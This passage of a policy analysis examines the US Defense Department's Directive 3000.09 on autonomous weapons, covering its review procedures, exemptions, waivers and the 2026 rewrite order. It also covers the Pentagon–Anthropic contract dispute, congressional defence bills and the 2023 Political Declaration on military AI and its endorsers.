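The 2012 directive required these measures to "ensure" that the weapon would work as expected, while the 2023 version requires them to provide "sufficient confidence" that it will. Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the original, called this a softer requirement in *NOTEWORTHY*, a line-by-line commentary on the new text. The newer wording is also more realistic, since no amount of testing can guarantee how a machine will behave somewhere it has never been. But the directive gives no figure for how much confidence is sufficient. It makes one senior official responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds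 for risk and reliability, which Scharre expected to help determine how safe is safe enough.

The first version of the directive required a weapon to finish its attacks within the time its commander intended. The 2023 version added a geographic limit, and Scharre concluded that the Pentagon cannot field an autonomous weapon that is unbounded in time and space. A drone that searches a ten-kilometre square for half an hour and then stops would meet this rule, but one that roams until it finds something to attack would not. The directive sets no maximum area or duration, so a six-hour search of a whole province would also meet the rule if the commander intended it.

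Software updates can also make a weapon less safe after it enters service, so the Pentagon requires further tests to confirm that an update has not weakened critical safety features. Testers must look for new "operating states", which for a drone might include searching, tracking and attacking, and for changes in how the weapon moves from one state to another. If an update let a drone go straight from searching to attacking without waiting for an operator, the Pentagon might have to test the whole system again.

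The 2023 version made this rule more flexible. In 2012 the Department of Defense required tests of every new or revised operating state. Now the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads the Pentagon's independent testing office, directs when and how to conduct them. Retesting therefore depends more on that office's judgment and resources. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

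### A loitering munition goes through senior review

Suppose the US Army wants a new loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. A soldier marks an area on a map and launches the drone. It searches that area for a certain model of enemy tank and attacks the first one it recognises.

The drone counts as autonomous because the soldier chooses only a model of tank, never a particular tank or formation.

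The Army can begin work without special permission. Horowitz said the directive does not cover the science and technology phase, which includes laboratory work, early prototypes and field experiments. The first senior review comes when the Army wants to start formal development. In a major programme, the review comes at a decision point called Milestone B, and in a smaller one, it comes after engineers have reviewed the preliminary design.

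Before then the Army must work out whether the drone needs senior review at all. It can ask the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, a body of Pentagon officials that the 2023 directive created. Four kinds of weapon are exempt:

| Exempt weapon | Could the Army's drone qualify? |
|---|---|
| A semi-autonomous weapon with no autonomous mode | Only after a redesign that left every choice of target or target group to an operator |
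| An operator-supervised weapon that protects bases or crewed vehicles and ships from sudden or massed attacks, and targets only equipment | No, because it hunts tanks instead of intercepting an attack |
| An operator-supervised weapon that defends uncrewed vehicles or vessels, and targets only equipment | Perhaps, if an operator could stop it and the Army used it to guard supply robots |
| A weapon that uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some electronic jamming | No, because it carries explosives |

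If no exemption applies, the Army sends its request to the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy. That official must approve the drone, and so must the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. At this stage they mostly examine designs and plans. They check that:

- commanders will be able to exercise appropriate judgment;
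- the drone will respect limits of time and area;
- the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets;
- the Army has a credible plan for testing;
- lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

After developing and testing the drone, the Army needs a second round of approvals before fielding it. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman decide again, this time with the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment instead of the one for research. By then, the Army must have assessed the drone's reliability under realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it doesn't work as intended. It must also have training in place for operators and a way to detect when changes in the drone's surroundings make failure more likely. Lawyers must have finished their review.

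The Army cannot avoid this second round by calling the drone a prototype, because "fielding" includes any operational use. If the officials refuse approval, then under the directive's flow chart the Army must not develop or field the system.

Approval covers the drone only for roughly the uses the officials considered. The Army might later want it to hunt radar trucks instead of tanks, or to fly over towns instead of desert. If the change is substantial, the drone must go through both reviews again. Scharre thought this addition was especially important because the 2012 version gave little guidance on modified weapons.

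### Exemptions and waivers

In combat, it can be hard to tell whether a weapon falls under the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The drones seem to be semi-autonomous because the brigade chose the formation, but if they search the area for individual tanks that may have belonged to it, they are making choices that the brigade did not make. The directive doesn't explain whether they may continue.

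A broken radio link can raise the same problem. The 2012 version required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles to make sure that the weapon would not start choosing its own targets if it lost contact with its operator. The 2023 version omits that explicit requirement, but it requires senior review for any weapon with an autonomous mode, unless another exemption applies. A drone that could start choosing its own targets after losing contact would have such a mode.

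The Pentagon also widened the exemptions for defensive weapons. Weapons that protect bases used to qualify only if they were in the same place as the people they protected, so that someone could shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. Now a weapon elsewhere on the network can qualify. This could help if an enemy disrupts communications before a missile attack. It could also lead to deaths if a distant weapon fires by mistake, as Patriot air-defence launchers did in 2003.

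The exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles was new in 2023. It is even broader because, as Scharre noticed, it isn't limited to sudden or massed attacks. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that much depends on the word "defending". On his reading, the military could give a supply-carrying robot dog an autonomous cannon without senior approval, and the robot could use it on enemy tanks it met along the way. The weapon must target equipment and not people, but an attack on a tank would usually also hit the people inside.

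Exempt weapons must still meet the general design and testing rules. The Pentagon must also make programmes document why their weapons are exempt, before development and again before fielding. Scharre described this as a step officials previously did not have to take. Under the 2012 version, a weapon could move through the purchasing system without anyone asking whether it needed senior review.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". Any of the four officials who take part in the reviews can request a waiver. The directive doesn't define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. Human Rights Watch counts the waiver among the significant loopholes that the Pentagon carried over from the 2012 directive.

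The second version of the directive seems to widen the loophole in one respect, because it no longer bars the Deputy Secretary from waiving the legal review. The change may have little practical effect, since a separate paragraph still requires the armed services to review the legality of any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon they acquire or modify. The waiver also doesn't cover the general testing rules. If the Army obtained a waiver for its drone, it would still have to test the weapon and consult its lawyers, but it would not have to persuade three senior officials that it had done so properly.

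### What the directive leaves out

The directive bans no weapon, so even the Army's drone, which kills without an operator's approval, could pass both reviews. Its testing rules and limits on time and area do restrain a military that would otherwise move faster, so Mary Wareham, the founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, went too far when she concluded that "it's not a policy of self-restraint". But these rules only restrain how the United States builds autonomous weapons, and they give rivals no assurance that American forces will go without them.

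Several kinds of technology also fall outside the directive:

- cyber weapons, even fully autonomous ones;
- unarmed vehicles, such as surveillance drones;
- mines, unguided munitions, and munitions that an operator steers by hand;
- any system that is not a weapon.

The last exclusion matters more as armed forces use AI to plan attacks. AI models can help US troops identify likely targets. NOTUS cites reports that Anthropic's Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US campaign against Iran in 2026. If a person reviews the model's suggestions and orders a strike with an ordinary missile, the model is arguably not part of a weapon system. According to Just Security, it is unclear where such AI belongs in the Pentagon's categories.

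The directive also applies only to organisations within the Department of Defense. An armed drone controlled by the Central Intelligence Agency, which is a separate body, would not need the Pentagon's senior review.

The directive does not require a "human in the loop". That phrase never appears in Pentagon policy, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS. But in June 2026 a defence official told NOTUS that, under Directive 3000.09, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities".

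If "in the loop" has its usual meaning, the official was wrong, because the directive allows weapons that choose their own targets. The official may have meant only that a person always decides to use the weapon and takes responsibility for it, which is true of almost any weapon, including a landmine.

A foreign government that believed the official might conclude that the United States had given up weapons that choose their own targets. If American forces then fielded one, after both reviews and in compliance with the directive, that government would think the United States had broken a promise.

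### What is known of its use

For more than six years after the first directive, the Pentagon apparently held no senior reviews. In March 2019, a spokesperson said that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". In November 2022, the Congressional Research Service (2022) noted reports that the department was still developing a handbook for the officials who would conduct the reviews.

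The lack of reviews has several possible explanations, only some of which involve restraint. The military may not have proposed any weapon that needed one. The Deputy Secretary may have waived the requirement, as Breaking Defense pointed out. Programmes may have stayed in the experimental phase, or their managers may never have asked whether the rule applied. The lack of reviews doesn't mean that the United States had no autonomous weapons. Its warships have long carried defensive systems such as Aegis and Phalanx, which can fire at incoming missiles without an operator's approval for each shot. These systems fit the exemption for protecting crewed ships.

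After the 2023 update, officials stopped saying whether any weapon had gone through review. Journalists asked several times that year, and a spokesperson replied that the department could not comment on particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*. In August 2023, a senior Pentagon expert said "We have started that process," but couldn't discuss it "because it's not unclassified". This suggests that at least one weapon had entered review by then, though the expert may have been describing preparations. DefenseScoop (2024) described officials as still "tight-lipped" in December 2024.

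In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had or was developing lethal autonomous weapons. Later that year, Just Security wrote that it knew of no report that the US military had deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon, nor of any official denial that it had. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* states that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any of the newest AI models in such a weapon.

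### What a foreign government could observe

The directive works well as an example in that a foreign government can read all of it, compare it with the 2012 version and copy the procedure into its own rules. The government could appoint three officials to approve each weapon twice, and require tests against an enemy that adapts.

It works much less well as evidence that the United States is being careful. Russian or Chinese intelligence might learn that the Army's drone had reached combat units, but the drone would look the same whether it had passed both reviews, fitted an exemption or received a waiver. Even a government that obtained the test results could not easily judge whether they met the standard, because the public text doesn't define "sufficient confidence" or an "acceptable" level of risk.

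A law for fiscal year 2025 requires the Pentagon to give Congress a list of the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved, refused, exempted by waiver or still has under review. According to AGORA's *Reports on approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, an entry in a database of AI laws, the department may put details in a classified annex. Foreign governments may see only what the department leaves out of that annex.

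They can learn more from budgets and public audits. Anyone can see a proposal to cut the testing office's funding by two-thirds, and it would give a rival some reason to expect less careful testing. An October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, would do the same. Its staff surveyed officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, some of which identify targets. Four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment.

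The survey was small, included some early-stage projects and did not examine senior reviews. It mainly covered a 2021 memo. The audit's director said the department expected staff to follow the memo but had not made it a formal instruction. Even so, the findings are relevant to Directive 3000.09, which requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the ethical principles that the memo developed from. In 2023 the Pentagon authorised ten posts for the division that helps staff apply the responsible AI guidelines, and it had filled three of them by February 2026.

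## How easily can the United States undo its own rules?

A commitment device works only if it is hard for the state that made it to abandon. Directive 3000.09 is a weak one because a Deputy Secretary of Defense approved each of its two main versions, and a successor can replace it by signing a new one, without a vote in Congress or the agreement of any other government.

The directive has lasted longer than its legal position would suggest. The Obama administration issued it in 2012, and it survived all of Donald Trump's first term, though the Pentagon could have withdrawn it at any time. Joe Biden's officials kept much of the wording in 2023. Officials probably had little to gain by dropping it, partly because it bans no weapon and mostly requires things a careful army would want anyway. Trump's June 2026 order to rewrite the directive is a harder test of whether it will last.

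### Five ways to make the same promise

A government could put the same rule, such as a requirement to test every autonomous weapon against a deceptive enemy, into any of five kinds of document.

| Instrument | Who can undo it | How quickly | Who must be told | What undoing it costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon directive | The Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense, or the president by ordering them to | On signature | For Directive 3000.09, Congress's defence committees, within 30 days | An explanation to Congress |
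| Presidential memorandum | The president | On signature | The agencies that carry it out | Criticism, if the change is public |
| Statute | Congress and the president, or two-thirds of both houses without the president | Usually months | Everyone, because Congress votes in public | The effort of winning the votes |
| Political declaration | Any government that endorsed it, for itself | At once | No one, as a matter of law | Some of the other endorsers' trust |
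| Treaty | In practice, the president | After a notice period, often six months or a year | The other members | Their trust, and what they promised in return |

Presidential memoranda can be the quickest rules to undo. In October 2024 Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25, which set policy for AI in national security, as the law firm Crowell & Moring notes. Trump's memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, rescinded it and the accompanying guidance in one sentence. NSPM-11 is no harder to undo. It also ends with a standard clause under which it creates no right enforceable in court, so a company or a soldier harmed by a breach could not sue over it.

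Presidents can withdraw even from treaties, which look like the most solid commitments. In December 2001 George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, and six months later it was out, without a vote in the Senate. Russia had those six months to prepare, but the United States can rewrite a directive without giving rivals any notice.

A statute is the hardest to undo of the rules that the United States can make alone. It binds later presidents as much as the one who signed it, and a Secretary of Defense who dislikes it has to persuade Congress to change it. But its strength depends on how it is drafted, since it can contain a waiver or an expiry date, or repeat a vague phrase from the policy it replaces.

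### What Congress has to be told

Congress has not turned the directive into law. It has passed three laws about being told what happens to it, according to the Congressional Research Service:

- Section 251 of the defence act for fiscal year 2024 gives the Secretary of Defense 30 days to notify the defence committees of any change to the directive, describe it and explain the reasons.
- Section 1066 of the 2025 act requires a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, until the end of 2029.
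- Section 1061 of the 2026 act requires notice to Congress whenever an official waives the directive's senior review.

The last of these closed a gap, because until then a Deputy Secretary could waive the review for a particular weapon without having to notify Congress at the time. LawAI, a legal research institute, considers it one of the 2026 act's most important provisions for overseeing AI.

Under none of the three does the Pentagon need permission first. Suppose a Secretary of Defense deletes the senior review from the directive one January. The change takes effect on signature, and the committees receive an explanation by February. If they object, they usually act through the annual defence act, which Congress often finishes in December. The president can veto the act, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Congress can hold hearings in the meantime, but the Army could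 spend most of the year developing drones that no senior official had reviewed.

An official who weakens the rule must write an explanation and perhaps face an unpleasant hearing. These consequences are far too small to hold a government to the rule.

The reporting laws may do more to help other states notice a retreat. Two wary states can keep each other careful only if each finds out fairly soon when the other cheats. A notice that reaches the committees within 30 days could reach the newspapers soon afterwards, particularly if the opposition party dislikes the change. But section 251 does not require anyone to publish the notice, and the yearly report can include a classified annex.

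Some retreats would not trigger these laws. Officials could leave the text unchanged but interpret its exemptions more broadly. An exempted weapon needs no waiver, so there would be no waiver notice, and the yearly report might not mention the weapon either. The Pentagon could also keep every testing rule but employ fewer people to apply them. Congress would notice this in the budget only if someone there connected the staffing cuts to the testing rules.

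### The rewrite of 2026

The first move in 2026 came on 9 January, when Hegseth instructed the department to require in its contracts that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Arms Control Association thought the order implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints.

The law of war applies to any weapon, but American policy permits autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service noted in April 2026 that Congress had not legislated on the department's use of AI models or on their reliability. Most of the specific limits are in the department's own policy, so a supplier that accepts "any lawful use" accepts whatever that policy allows, even if the department later rewrites it.

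On 5 June, in NSPM-11, Trump ordered the Secretary of War to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to have it reviewed every year after that. Previously, the department had up to ten years to reissue, update or cancel a directive. An army that begins developing a drone now may not field it for several years, so a foreign planner who wanted to match the American standard would have to guess the outcome of several reviews.

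The memorandum tells the Pentagon to loosen its rules, but it also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and orders standard methods for testing them. It calls for an AI test range if Congress provides the money, which would reassure a sceptical rival more than the list of required qualities. However, the memorandum also calls on officials to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and leaves them to decide which barriers are unnecessary. It also provides for a classified annex that foreign governments are not supposed to read.

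In June, readers disagreed about what the memorandum would do. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented it as a way to get the best AI to American forces while ensuring that they use it responsibly. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, argued that it removed guardrails and paid only lip service to civil liberties. The new directive will show which reading is more accurate for autonomous weapons.

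As of early December 2026, three months after the deadline, the Pentagon does not appear to have published an updated directive. NSPM-11 ordered an update but did not cancel the existing directive, so the 2023 version remains the latest public text. If the department has issued a new version privately, section 251 requires it to tell the defence committees.

The department has moved faster on fielding. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command's planners must propose a commander by 7 January 2027 and begin initial operations by October. A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the planners' memo, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities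 as necessary" if Congress passes no legislation. If officials expect to proceed without a law they need, a law that only requires them to report may not deter them much.

Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator and Marine Corps veteran, objected to the pace of the rewrite. In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, reported in DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, he warned that weaker reviews could lead to attacks on friendly troops, allies or civilians. Allies might then restrict American access to their bases and airspace. An enemy that understood this might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident.

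Gallego warns that the United States could lose a base, a penalty that does not depend on Congress and would hurt far more than a hearing. But allies would impose it after an accident, not when the United States rewrites its rules, so a government confident in its weapons could ignore the risk. A rival would have little reason to count on this penalty to prevent a rewrite.

### Can a supplier hold the government to a limit?

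Most autonomous weapons need software, and private companies make the most capable AI models. If a company's contract forbids a use that government policy allows, the contract might commit the government to a limit it never intended to set. A 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, tested this.

In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic relaxed its usual terms for national security work but kept two prohibitions, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". The first was stricter than Directive 3000.09, which allows an autonomous weapon if senior officials approve it. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses", according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit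 Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post that draws on the later court opinion. Anthropic refused.

On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Hegseth formally found in March that Claude presented a significant supply chain risk, and the department's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days.

The government's case is that it should decide how the military uses AI, because an elected government answers to voters and courts for how it fights and a supplier doesn't. After Anthropic asked how the military was using Claude, officials began to worry that the company might try to limit operations it disliked, according to reports collected by the Congressional Research Service. A defence official made the related point to NOTUS that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not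 within the software itself". NSPM-11 later turned officials' worry into policy by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can disable or block an AI system that American forces depend on.

Anthropic's case rested mainly on reliability. Amodei accepted that autonomous weapons might be critical to national defence, but argued that today's most advanced models "are simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons. A company that knows its product's faults has some claim to decide which uses it will sell it for. The disagreement was also more about what the Pentagon would be allowed to do in future than about what it was already doing, since it is not publicly known to use Claude, or any similar model, inside an autonomous weapon.

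The department issued two designations against Anthropic, and the courts have split over them. A federal district court in California granted the company a preliminary injunction against one on 26 March. The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other in April and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that continuing to build Claude into its systems was a security risk under a 2018 procurement law.

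On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling conflicts with the California court's decision on the parallel designation and gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words described a different kind of threat. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

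Whatever the full court does, a supplier's terms bind the government only while the government wants that supplier. The Pentagon had similar contracts with three other companies and could order Claude removed. Replacing it was a burden, since Anthropic described Claude as reportedly the department's most widely used model of its kind, and the department allowed up to six months for the change. That is a greater burden than giving Congress an explanation, but the department chose to accept it.

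A supplier's contractual limit is most believable when the company can enforce it, for example by withdrawing the model or training it to refuse. But the White House memorandum, NSPM-11, tells agencies to rule out this ability, so the government treats as a danger something that would reassure a foreign rival. The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policy, allowing exceptions of no more than a year. Other suppliers now have a strong reason not to write such limits into their contracts.

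### The defence bill for 2027

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, warned Congress in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that if lawmakers did nothing, contractors, technology companies and executive officials would set the rules "with no clear law to follow". The Senate Armed Services Committee took up the subject in its draft of the annual defence act for fiscal year 2027, which it approved 18 to 9, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

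The draft would write the directive's main features into law. It would require fail-safe mechanisms for taking manual control, in addition to the human judgment, supervision and intervention described earlier, and it would put the existing senior review into statute. If the bill passed in that form, a Secretary of Defense could no longer abolish the review by rewriting the directive.

Two other provisions go beyond the directive. The Pentagon would have to keep an incident repository covering failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This would mainly help the Pentagon learn from its own mistakes, though a rival might also learn from any parts it published. The draft would also forbid using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It does not include the ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate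 bill.

The nuclear provision is a clearer promise than the one on human judgment. Foreign officials can understand "no AI decision to launch" without further definition, even if they cannot check compliance. Repeating the word "appropriate" in a statute would make the human judgment standard much harder to repeal but no clearer.

The committee's draft includes safeguards, but it also urges the department to "maximize uses" of military AI and would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems. Republicans on the committee accepted the safeguards, which came largely from a Democratic bill, into the main text. That suggests the rules have some support in both parties, which matters for how long a statute would last.

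The House version is less demanding. It would require the Pentagon to update its policy on autonomous and AI-enabled systems and consider many of the same issues, but would leave most of the substance to the department. It goes further than the directive in one respect. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the Pentagon would need guidelines for AI that recommends targets or helps plan attacks, even when the AI is not part of a weapon. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, sees both versions as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy. The House text is a weak check because the department would write the new guidelines and could presumably rewrite them later.

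Progress on the bill has been slow. On 14 July, senators voted 50 to 46 to begin debating their version, short of the 60 votes needed (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate's was still the committee draft, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026). A new text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), followed on 8 December. It provides for a joint explanatory statement, which usually accompanies a compromise between the two chambers. It was still a bill on that date, and negotiators may have changed or dropped the AI provisions in the June drafts.

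### Is a rule that can change still worth having?

The best defence of revocable rules is that military AI changes faster than Congress can amend laws. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on military AI would be outdated within six months, and that policymakers must consider what adversaries are about to field. A detailed statute written for the drones of 2012 might now forbid sensible designs and fail to cover dangerous ones.

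Because officials can rewrite the directive freely, they have also been able to strengthen it. In 2023 they added the geographic limit on attacks and the duty to document exemptions without needing a vote. Officials might not have issued the directive in 2012 if they had thought it would be permanent. A government that can't predict what its rivals will build has good reason to refuse an irrevocable promise, and a flexible standard protects soldiers and civilians while it is in force.

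Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 version, said it was written to adapt to new technology. He was not very worried about another update because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons, but he thought Congress could make a difference by putting the central role of human judgment into law. These views are consistent because a military's interest in reliable weapons gives some protection to the testing rules but less to a rule requiring human involvement in decisions. A commander under pressure may see that involvement as a delay.

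Even a modest chance of a rewrite can keep a rule that American forces obey today from reassuring a rival. The reassurable rival in the earlier worked example finishes its tests only if it sees at least a two-thirds chance that the United States is being careful. Suppose it is 80 percent sure that American forces follow the present directive, but sees a separate 20 percent chance that a new version will drop the tests before its own drone is ready. It then sees a 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent, chance that American care will continue, and it rushes. If a statute halved the risk of a rewrite to 10 percent, that chance would rise to 72 percent and the rival would finish its tests. These numbers are invented for illustration.

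Congress could reduce that risk without freezing the technical details by putting a few lasting requirements into law, such as human judgment, senior review and realistic testing, and letting the Pentagon decide how to meet them. The Senate draft comes fairly close. Congress could also change the order of events in section 251 by requiring the Pentagon to publish any weakening of the directive some months before it takes effect. The Pentagon could still weaken the directive, but other governments would know in advance, much as treaty members do when one of them gives notice of withdrawal.

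## What did states promise in the 2023 Political Declaration, and who signed?

On 16 February 2023, three weeks after the Pentagon reissued Directive 3000.09, the State Department invited other governments to accept similar rules. At a summit in The Hague, it launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a list of good practices for armed forces that use AI. Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state for arms control, called the American approach "responsible speed", meaning that a military should pursue the benefits of AI while taking care to use it safely and lawfully.

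For more than eight months, no other government publicly signed. In April, *Making Unilateral Norms for Military AI Multilateral* (2023), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), still called the text a unilateral statement and urged the United States to bring in its closest allies. A law journal's account, *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), recorded no endorsers as late as 30 October. On 1 November, Vice President Kamala Harris announced in London that 32 states, including the United States, had endorsed the Declaration (some reports counted 31). By then American diplomats had negotiated a new text with the other endorsers.

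This is modest evidence about whether other states will copy a visible standard. They didn't sign the original American text, but dozens signed a version they had helped change. Some may simply have been waiting for the revision.

### What changed between February and November

The February text contained twelve statements, which Inside Unmanned Systems reproduced. The November text has ten measures, followed by six commitments about carrying them out.

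The most important loss was a statement that people should stay in control of and involved in every action critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. It went further than Directive 3000.09, which doesn't explicitly mention nuclear weapons. The November text doesn't mention them either. *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (Depp, 2024) says many signatories were reluctant to agree to limits on nuclear weapons because they thought doing so would make the weapons seem legitimate. That reluctance contributed to the statement's removal.

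American policy hardly changed as a result, since the United States had already made the same promise with Britain and France in 2022. The Arms Control Association quotes a nearly identical pledge from the document produced by a 2024 summit in Seoul, and in November of that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Depp considered the other changes either improvements or very minor. Some were improvements. The new text warns against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's recommendation without thinking, and asks states to consider using AI to protect civilians. But several changes made the Declaration less useful to a foreign government that wanted to know how careful an endorser was being:

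- In February, armed forces were supposed to "adopt, publish, and implement" principles for AI. The word "publish" later disappeared from this measure, although endorsers now promise to release "appropriate information" about what they have done.
- "Appropriate levels of human judgment", the phrase at the centre of the Pentagon's directive, gave way to "appropriate care".
- The first version said engineers should design systems so that someone could switch them off if they misbehaved. The second gives this only as an example of an appropriate safeguard.
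- A promise to discuss how the practices should apply to exports of military AI disappeared.

### The ten measures

The Declaration covers every military use of AI, including payroll and recruitment. It therefore applies to AI that suggests targets to a human planner. Directive 3000.09 arguably doesn't cover such AI when it isn't part of a weapon.

The table below labels a measure "checkable" if someone with full access to a defence ministry's files and equipment could tell whether the ministry had complied, and "general" if the answer would depend mostly on opinion.

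| Measure | What endorsers should do | Checkable or general? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Ensure that their armed forces adopt and apply these principles | Adoption is checkable; application is general |
| B | Take steps, such as legal reviews, to keep the use of AI lawful, and consider using AI to protect civilians | Legal reviews are checkable; the rest is general |
| C | Have senior officials oversee AI whose use could have serious consequences | Partly checkable: a ministry can name the officials, but "effectively" has no test |
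| D | Take proactive steps to minimise unintended bias | General |
| E | Ensure that staff exercise appropriate care | General |
| F | Let their own defence staff examine and audit the methods, data and documents behind each system | Checkable |
| G | Train the people who use AI or approve its use | Partly checkable: courses leave records, but "sufficiently understand" is general |
| H | Give each system explicit, well-defined uses and design it for them | Mostly checkable |
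| I | Test systems rigorously throughout their lives, and ensure that those that keep learning stay safe | Partly checkable: tests leave records, but "rigorous" has no threshold |
| J | Install safeguards against failure, such as a means of switching a system off | Partly checkable: a switch is checkable, but the choice of safeguards is general |

Suppose an army buys software that recognises tanks in drone footage. It could comply with measure H by recording that the software is meant for use in open country in daylight, and with measure F by obtaining the training data from the supplier. An inspector could quickly confirm both. It would be much harder to establish whether the officer using the software took "appropriate care" on a particular night.

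Some of the vagueness has a good reason. Steene and Jenks (2023), two Pentagon advisers, explain that testing should be stricter where a failure would do more harm. A single numerical threshold could hardly suit both a payroll program and a missile. Measure D covers only "unintended" bias because some bias is deliberate. For example, an army may want its promotion software to favour people who speak foreign languages.

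Steene, who helped develop the Declaration, and Jenks also make clear that outsiders have no right to carry out the audits in measure F. They give the Pentagon's senior reviews, which are equally private, as an example of the oversight in measure C. Only the state that made the promise can therefore check the measures that are easiest to check.

### A promise without inspectors

The Declaration isn't legally binding. Steene and Jenks write that it neither changes endorsers' existing obligations under international law nor adds new ones. It provides for no verification system, inspectors, standard reports or penalties. A state that wanted to know whether another endorser was testing its drones would have to ask that state or spy on it.

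The United States wanted the Declaration to be non-binding. In March 2023 the U.S. State Department (2023) told Breaking Defense that the Declaration consisted of non-binding guidelines built on existing Pentagon policy and practice, and that this was not the right time to start negotiating a binding agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. Thirty-three Latin American and Caribbean countries had just called for such an agreement. An official of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the Declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and accused the United States of trying to undermine work on a treaty.

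The strongest language is in the six closing commitments. The ten measures describe what states "should" do, but the endorsers say they "will" implement them, continue discussions with each other and encourage other countries to join. They also promise to make their commitment public and release information about how they are carrying it out. This last promise is the easiest to check from abroad, although each state decides what information is "appropriate".

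### Who endorsed it

Support grew quickly at first. Later in November 2023, the U.S. State Department named 45 governments that had joined the United States, and *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023) put the total at 47 on 22 November. According to the Congressional Research Service, the total reached 54 by March 2024 and 58 by 27 November 2024.

CNAS's *The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails* noted that China and Russia were not among the first signatories. Neither has joined since. According to Depp, India, Pakistan, Israel, Norway and the Philippines had not signed by March 2024. Norway is a NATO member, and he thought the United States might want to base autonomous systems in the Philippines. He worried that allies who hadn't agreed on how to use military AI might refuse to work with American systems they considered unsafe.

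The endorsers held their first full meeting on 19 and 20 March 2024. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) records 161 participants from 60 countries, so some governments attended without having endorsed the declaration. The endorsers planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States.

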